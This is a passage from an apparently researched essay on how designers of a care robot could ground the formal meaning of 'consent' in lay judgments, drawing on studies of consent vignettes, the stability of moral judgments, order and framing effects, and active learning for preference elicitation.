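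The experiments support G2 less firmly than they first appear to. Incapacity lowered the ratings every time, but in both surgery experiments the average stayed above the midpoint of 4, so people still leaned towards calling it consent. Only the average for Jessica, the bracelet's owner, fell clearly below the midpoint. Strong medication had left her unable to think, which makes her the closest match for Mrs Hall under sedation. The incapable surgery patient's condition had no such temporary cause, and the story described him as "not able and intelligent like most adults". The bracelet story differs in other ways too, including a selfish friend who wants the money, so the experiments don't show that the medication explains the gap. But the gap is another reason to test vignettes about both dementia and sedation.

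The bracelet result also comes from 153 of the 303 participants. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers left the rest out of the main analysis because 143 failed at least one comprehension check and another seven wrote gibberish.

### What the check would conclude about Mrs Hall

All four of G1's conditions hold in each of the following cases.

| What happens | Closest story | Average verdict |
|---|---|---|
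| Her son hides that he wants to show her flat to a buyer | police lie about what they are looking for in a flat | 82 of 100 |
| Her son threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret | Kevin makes the same threat | 31 of 100 |
| A stranger poses as her son and gets the video | the twin poses as the boyfriend | 26 of 100 |
| Strong medication leaves her unable to think | Jessica agrees to sell her bracelet | 2.8 on the scale from 1 to 7 |

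If the results carry over, most judges would say that Mrs Hall consented even though her son misled her about the video. Their verdicts would reveal that G1 fails to mention threats, impersonation and medication, but would match G1 on the hidden purpose. After a few rounds of repair, the designers would arrive at G4 minus the condition "not misled", and judges' verdicts on further scenarios of the same kind would confirm it.

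These predictions are uncertain, since sharing a video is less serious than sex or a police search. The evidence also comes mostly from one group of researchers and from Americans who take online surveys. None of these experiments varied whether the person withdrew her consent, so they do not test that part of G1.

### Should ordinary use decide?

Suppose a care company promises families that its robot never sends video without consent, and has a proof of this. If "consent" has a technical meaning in the proof, the company has not proved what the families think it promised. Sommers discusses a similar argument about criminal law. The legal theorists Paul Robinson and Joshua Kleinfeld want the law to follow the community's sense of justice, partly because people are less willing to obey rules that seem unfair.

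Supporters of ordinary use can add that the verdicts are not careless. Participants distinguished lies from threats, and lies about an act from lies about the reasons for it. When they thought that Jessica's consent was invalid, they usually also thought that the innocent buyer of her bracelet had to give it back. Demaree-Cotton, in a talk at the University of Oxford, argued that the ordinary concept is relevant to ethical theory. The experts also disagree with one another. American courts often say that consent obtained by deception is no consent, but Sommers counts only seven states in which any fraud invalidates consent to sex, and courts have accepted suspects' consent to let undercover police into their homes.

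The opposing view is that consent exists so that people can control what happens to them according to their own priorities. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, somebody who sprinkles arsenic on her eggs because she thinks it is salt has not chosen to eat arsenic. Likewise, Mrs Hall has not chosen to help sell her flat. *No Way Around Consent* (2013) argues that any tenable principle of rape law must take consent seriously and therefore recognise rape by deception. Under the lay standard, other people decide which facts are important, so Brett gets more protection against an examination of the wrong body part than against the lie he cared about more. Sommers calls this illiberal and rejects the idea that surveys can settle what the law should be.

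Some participants also reasoned in ways that would be unfair to Mrs Hall. They said that deceived people should have checked the facts for themselves, which an 81-year-old talking to her son's robot can hardly do. (Sommers doubts that blaming victims explains the overall pattern, because one could equally blame Ann for getting drunk or for telling Kevin her secret.)

The case against copying the lay verdict seems stronger for a rule that permits the robot to act. If the proof allows lies about purpose, a robot that benefits from getting a yes can learn to lie. The designers can avoid this by requiring both the lay and the expert conditions, but that doesn't work where consent creates a duty, as with the call to Mrs Hall's doctor.

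The company should then state the stricter condition openly: "The robot does not send a video if somebody misled her about it." Sommers gives similar advice to legislators. Iowa's law on false imprisonment names force, threats and deception, which leaves little doubt. Arizona's law on sexual assault covers victims who are deceived about "the nature of the act", and she expects many jurors to find that this excludes the HIV case, because they think the nature of the act was sex. Designers could give lay judges the written definition before showing them scenarios. The verdicts would then test whether the formula matches that definition, and designers would no longer treat them as evidence about the everyday word.

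### Asking about consent and permission separately

The designers could also keep the ordinary meaning of "consent" and put the additional protection elsewhere. For each scenario in which G1 is true, they would ask whether Mrs Hall consented and whether the robot may send the video:

| She consented | The robot may send it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | nothing |
| yes | no | the rule, by adding a condition besides consent |
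| no | yes | the grounding, and the rule if it needs an exception |
| no | no | the grounding |

People can judge consent valid and still think the act consented to was wrong. When Jessica was capable but agreed without thinking, participants leaned towards calling her consent valid (4.8 out of 7), and 57% considered the buyer the bracelet's rightful owner. But they thought her friend was wrong to sell it, rating the sale 2.4 for moral permissibility, an objection that a designer who asked only about consent would have missed.

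The answers are still not independent. Participants who read that Sophia's surgeon lied tended to agree that he was wrong to lie but not to operate. Judges may likewise say that the son was wrong to deceive his mother but that the robot, which told no lie, is allowed to send the video. The designers therefore have to specify in the vignette whether the robot knows the son's purpose. Judges may also answer the second question with objections unrelated to consent, such as a dislike of cameras in the home, so the designers need to know the judges' reasons before adding a condition.

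Privacy researchers have used a version of the second question on a much larger scale. Their surveys build on *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit its context. A flow has five parts: the sender, the person the information is about, the type of information, the recipient, and the condition under which it is sent. An example is "The robot sends video of Mrs Hall to her son if she has consented." A program can fill in this template to produce 60 questions from only four recipients, three types of information and five conditions.

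Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Privacy Expectations by Crowdsourcing Contextual Informational Norms*, put about 1,400 questions about privacy expectations to more than 450 people. They found strong majorities in the answers and turned the majority answers into logical rules, which a program could check for consistency. Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) did the same kind of survey for smart homes in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*. In less than six hours and for $2,800, they had 1,731 American adults judge the acceptability of 3,840 information flows. Respondents found flows more acceptable when the owner had consented and less acceptable when the information was used for advertising.

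So generating and judging thousands of scenarios is affordable. But the questions in these surveys mention consent and leave each participant to decide what it means. Someone who accepts a flow "if she has consented" may be imagining a fully informed yes. To test a grounding, the designers would have to replace that phrase with the facts, such as "if she said yes after her son misled her about the reason".

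### Dictionaries and examples of use

Designers who care about ordinary use could look for it in a dictionary or a *corpus*, a large searchable collection of texts, instead of paying for surveys. *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, 2020) tested this shortcut by asking people about borderline cases of everyday words, such as whether an aeroplane is a vehicle. Some participants relied on their own understanding of the word, others on a dictionary definition, and others on corpus data about how people use it.

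Neither the dictionary nor the corpus reliably led to the same verdicts as people's own understanding. The dictionary tended to produce broader readings and the corpus narrower ones, probably because a definition such as "a means of carrying people or goods" fits almost anything that moves, whereas people mostly write about typical vehicles. Tobia warns against concluding that a word excludes a use just because the use doesn't appear in a corpus.

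For consent, the two shortcuts would probably make opposite errors. A short definition such as "permission or agreement" would count a yes murmured under sedation as consent, which would be wrong and unsafe. A definition based on a corpus might exclude a resident who calls out "Show my daughter the roses!", because the corpus would contain many signed forms and few cases like hers.

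## Whether people give the same verdict twice

The surveys on consent asked each person about a given story only once. If some people who said that Ellen or Jessica consented would have said the opposite a week later, then the answers that designers take to show what "consent" means are partly due to chance. The best evidence on whether people give the same answer when asked again comes from studies of moral judgments, especially choices about who should receive a kidney.

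### The same kidney patients, ten times over

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people recruited online which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices in each. Six pairs appeared in every session. To make these pairs harder to recognise, the researchers swapped the patients' left and right positions and changed the order of the facts.

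The experiment had two runs, and the analysis covered the 19 people in one and the 52 in the other who had given at least half of the 600 answers. Three of the repeated pairs of patients were meant to be easy to choose between and three hard. In one hard pair from the larger run, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years and had an elderly dependant. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited 3 years and had no dependants. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

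Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that match their most common answer. Somebody who picks A in eight sessions out of ten is 80% stable, and nobody can score below 50%. In the larger study, average stability was above 98% for each easy pair and between 86% and 88% for the hard ones.

These scores make people look steadier than a survey that asks twice would. If a person's stability is s, two of her answers picked at random differ with probability 2s(1 − s). For the pair described above, stability averaged m = 0.864 with a standard deviation of 0.144, so the average chance of a difference is

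2 × (m(1 − m) − 0.144²) ≈ 0.19.

So about one time in five, a participant would have contradicted herself.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changed answers. On that pair, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, because the patients in one easy pair differed in all five facts and answers were still 99% stable. Stability depended instead on how close the decision was. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact and added up the weights for each patient. The closer the two totals were, the less stable the person's answers to the hard pairs.

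People also differed widely in how consistent they were. On the hard pairs, some always repeated their earlier answer, while others repeated it no more often than chance. Only 5 of the 52 people gave consistent answers on all six repeated pairs.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. These participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the facts supported different answers. People who took more facts into account gave less consistent answers. Another 1,006 people started the study but did not complete three valid sessions, so those who remained may be more conscientious than average.

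Both studies made people choose a patient. Non-experts who can answer "unsure" may switch between yes and no less often, because they can give that answer when a case is close.

### Moral dilemmas a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which somebody could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again about a week later, with the characters renamed. Nearly half of the ratings changed. On average across the dilemmas, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, with a range of 8% to 20%. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points, and 54% of participants reversed at least one of their six judgments.

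Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about dilemmas like these were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires about morality, even though the dilemmas are meant to be hard.

A reversal rate of 14% would result if everybody had a fixed opinion and each answer differed from it 7.6% of the time, since 2 × 0.076 × 0.924 ≈ 0.14. The 7.6% figure is close to the 10% error rate assumed for lay judges in the earlier calculations, but it measures only inconsistency. A retest cannot reveal the mistake of a judge who always believes that a son may consent for his mother.

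### Effects of order and wording

In one version of the trolley problem, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it to a track where it will kill one person. In another, the same person can save them by pushing a heavy man in front of it. Most people reject pushing the man. People who judge that version first are less willing to accept diverting the trolley.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether training protects against order effects, and found effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order of the cases also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. If judges see a series of scenarios before being asked to approve a written definition of consent, the order of the scenarios will therefore probably affect whether they approve it.

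Asking people to think harder may not make their verdicts more consistent. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made philosophers wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the scenario, but this did not reduce the effects of order or wording. According to the study's manuscript, the effects were no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion.

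*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order affects people's judgment of an action only when the action is normally judged acceptable and comes immediately after a case they find unacceptable. If judgments about consent work the same way, a story in which Mrs Hall's son threatens her could make judges say that an ordinary yes in the next story isn't consent. The designers would then record a false inclusion and tighten a correct formula. They can reduce this risk by showing each judge the stories in a different random order and checking whether verdicts on ordinary cases depend on what came before.

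Wording raises a similar problem, and the usual experiment, which gives each wording to a different group, can't measure how many people it affects. Suppose 60% of one group say that Mrs Hall "consented" to the video and 50% of another group deny that the robot filmed her "without her consent". If a single group had given both sets of answers, anywhere from 10% to 90% of its members could have contradicted themselves. Researchers can find the actual figure by giving both wordings to the same people, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did in *Moral framing effects within subjects* for four types of framing effect. They concluded that the results strengthen the case against relying on some moral judgments.

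### Why close calls are unstable

A simple model explains why people change their minds most about close calls. Let b be the balance of reasons as a judge sees them, positive if they favour "she consented" and negative if they don't. Something random, such as her mood or which detail she notices first, also affects each verdict. A common assumption is that she says "she consented" with probability

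P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵇ).

Boerstler and colleagues used the same kind of formula to estimate the weights in the kidney study. Two independent verdicts by the same judge then differ with probability 2P(1 − P):

| Balance of reasons b | Chance that she says "consented" | Chance that two verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |

Designers should expect verdicts to be very stable at some edges of a definition and unstable at others, because an edge case for the formula can still be easy for people to judge. If Mrs Hall says no instead of yes, one variable changes and G1 becomes false, but nobody will hesitate over the verdict. People are more likely to waver if she has taken half her usual sedative and can follow part of the conversation.

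Boerstler and colleagues point out that finding where a person draws the line requires her answers to cases near it, and those are her least reliable answers.

The size of the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose two groundings are equally likely to match a judge's meaning, and they disagree about a scenario. If she answers in line with her own meaning with probability r, her verdict carries

1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

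bits of information, where one bit is what a perfectly reliable answer would provide. At r = 0.9 this is 0.53 bits, at r = 0.7 only 0.12, and at r = 0.5 nothing. To choose between G1 and G2, designers should thus describe a heavily sedated Mrs Hall, about whom judges will be fairly consistent. They need the half dose only when they want to know how much capability is enough, and then they need many more verdicts.

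### Choosing the most informative question

In *active learning*, a program uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested whether this still works when people are inconsistent. They simulated people who choose between two patients, mostly by adding up weighted facts, and compared two active methods with random questions. One picks the pair closest to the current estimate of the person's dividing line between choosing one patient and the other. The other, which is Bayesian, picks the pair whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the person's preferences.

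The results depended on what was wrong with the answers:

- When a random error affected each answer, so that close calls suffered most, the Bayesian method still learned more than random questions did.
- When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, the active methods had almost no advantage.
- When the simulated person changed her mind after 20 or 30 questions and there were ten facts to weigh, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. With only five facts, the Bayesian method often recovered.
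- When the person used facts that the program didn't have, accuracy fell for every method, and the advantage of active learning shrank as more facts were missing.

A change of mind hurts active learning because the program keeps choosing questions based on answers the person would no longer give. The program can discount old answers, but someone has to know in advance that a change is likely.

Missing facts are the bigger concern for a grounding, because neither active nor random selection can reveal a variable that the world model lacks. Random selection at least takes less work to set up.

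The order of the scenarios can also affect people's verdicts. If two judges disagree about the first scenario, an adaptive program will show them different scenarios from then on, which can push their verdicts further apart. The designers might then mistake an effect of the questionnaire for a disagreement about consent. To check for this, they could give all the judges some of the same scenarios in random order.

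A language model can generate questions that no search through a list of variables would produce. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced GATE, a framework that uses free-form questions generated by a model to find out what people want. It reports initial evidence that this is sometimes more accurate and takes less effort than alternatives, including active learning. Newer models probably generate better questions than the 2023 models it used. According to the paper, real legal and medical decisions have more complicated edge cases than the tasks it tested.

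For Mrs Hall, a model might generate the question "Would it matter what her son wanted the video for?" This could reveal the missing variable immediately, but it is a leading question, since few people will say that the purpose doesn't matter once someone has mentioned it. The designers should treat a yes as a hypothesis and test it with scenarios shown to judges who have not heard the question.

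### Noise or learning?

A changed verdict, which has so far counted as a mistake, could also mean that the person has understood something. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) describes *criteria drift* among people who grade language model outputs. People need criteria to grade, but grading helps them work out their criteria, and some criteria seem to depend on the particular outputs they have seen.

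The same could happen with consent. A judge may count a yes given to a stranger on the phone as consent, then read about a man who poses as Mrs Hall's son and realise that it matters who receives the video. If she then wants to take back her first verdict, the later one is better, and averaging the two would discard what she learned.

The two explanations predict different results if the designers ask more than twice:

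| What to measure | If changes are noise | If changes are learning |
|---|---|---|
| A third verdict after the first two differ | matches the first as often as the second | usually matches the second |
| Changes between sessions further apart | no more frequent | more frequent, until opinions settle |
| Stability in later sessions | the same as at the start | higher |
| Judges who saw the cases in different orders | keep scattering around the same answer | move towards the same answer |
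| The judge's reason for changing | none, or one that varies | a fact or principle she had overlooked |

Most results from the third round of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, which included 241 of the same people, suggest that the changes in judgment were noise. People who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds were more likely to reverse again, with odds about five times as high. People who said they had changed their minds through thinking or discussion accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. However, the correlation between successive rounds rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.74, so some people may have been settling on a view.

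Keswani and colleagues (2025) found more variety. They fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. About half of the participants gradually came to rely on fewer facts. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would favor the later ones. A smaller group of 55 used many facts in much the same way throughout but still gave unstable answers. Another 153 kept changing how much weight they gave each fact.

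Simple models of moral choice do not capture these differences. One such model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and weights were both unstable than for the 147 whose answers and weights were both stable. Its predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as more questions passed. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why somebody changed, and that researchers also need to collect reasons.

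### How many scenarios, and in what order

If changes in verdict are mostly noise, designers should repeat at least some scenarios, randomise their order and keep sessions short. With 20 judges who each see ten scenarios twice, they get 200 pairs of verdicts. If 14% of the pairs differ, the margin of error is about five percentage points, or somewhat more because verdicts from the same person are related. Designers can then use the measured rate of changed verdicts instead of an assumed error rate. The repeats should include some hard cases, because an average over easy ones would hide inconsistency on the hard ones.

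If judges change their verdicts mostly because they are learning, they should first practise on a wide range of cases, including threats, lies, drowsiness and unprompted agreement. The designers would give more weight to later verdicts and let judges revise earlier ones. They would also need to show each judge more scenarios, at least until her answers stop changing.

The choice of practice cases can itself shape people's verdicts. To check for this, the designers could give each half of the judges a different practice set, then show everyone the same new scenarios. If the groups agree, practice has probably helped them apply a concept they share. If each group's verdicts follow its own practice set, the designers have taught two meanings of "consent". For the final test of a revised grounding, they should also recruit judges who have not seen the scenarios that led to the revision.

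### Verdicts on stories and on real events

A person might give consistent answers about stories and still judge real events differently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss the objection that participants take invented dilemmas less seriously than real ones. If so, some of the instability comes from the survey, and real judgments could be steadier. Boerstler and colleagues note that their participants had nothing at stake, and that doctors or kidney patients might waver for different reasons or by different amounts. Neither study compared survey answers with how people actually behave.

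The designers need to know whether judges who read a vignette and say "she consented" would say the same if they had been in the room, and whether Mrs Hall would agree with them. Whether judges would act on their own verdicts matters less for a grounding, because the robot does the acting. During a trial of the robot, the designers could ask residents after some of the videos whether they had agreed to what was sent. They would need to ask residents with poor memories soon after the video. They would then write vignettes from the robot's records of the same events and give them to lay judges. If residents deny consent much more often than the judges do, the vignettes leave out something important, perhaps how hard it was to refuse.

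### When verdicts stay split

When verdicts on whether Mrs Hall consented are evenly split, retesting shows whether individual judges are unsure or whether two groups hold firm but opposite views. In the hard kidney pair described earlier, choices were split 53% to 47%. If everyone had answered at random, average stability would have been around 60%, because even random answers favour one side slightly over ten or twenty repetitions. It was 86%, so most of the split came from people who disagreed with one another.

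When the same judges keep changing their verdicts, the case is probably a close call. Boerstler and colleagues suggest modelling indecision explicitly and warn that the people affected by a decision care about the outcome even if the person making it is indifferent. If verdicts on an action keep changing, a robot shouldn't treat the action as permitted just because the last judge said yes.

When two groups of judges disagree firmly, the designers should first check whether the scenario left out a fact by asking the judges what they assumed. If both groups assumed the same facts, collecting more verdicts will only give a more precise estimate of each group's size.

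The designers could then record the scenario as *contested* instead of forcing the grounding to say true or false. In practice this means writing two formulas. Let L be true only in states that judges clearly count as consent, and let U be true in every state except those that they clearly reject. The contested states are those where U is true and L is false. Each rule uses whichever formula is safer for its purpose:

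- The robot may send a video only if L is true.
- The robot must connect the call to Mrs Hall's doctor after a fall if U is true.

With two formulas, both rules can err on the safe side, which no single grounding allowed. A verifier can handle the two formulas in the usual way, since each is either true or false in any state. However, the robot will withhold some videos she would have liked to send and make some calls she didn't want. If a large share of ordinary days falls into the contested states, the cautious reading will make the robot nearly useless, and the designers will have to get someone with the authority to decide those cases.

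Sometimes the robot can leave a contested state by itself. Judges may never agree on whether the consent Mrs Hall gave in January, and has since forgotten, still counts in June, but if she is alert and able to decide now, the robot can ask her again.
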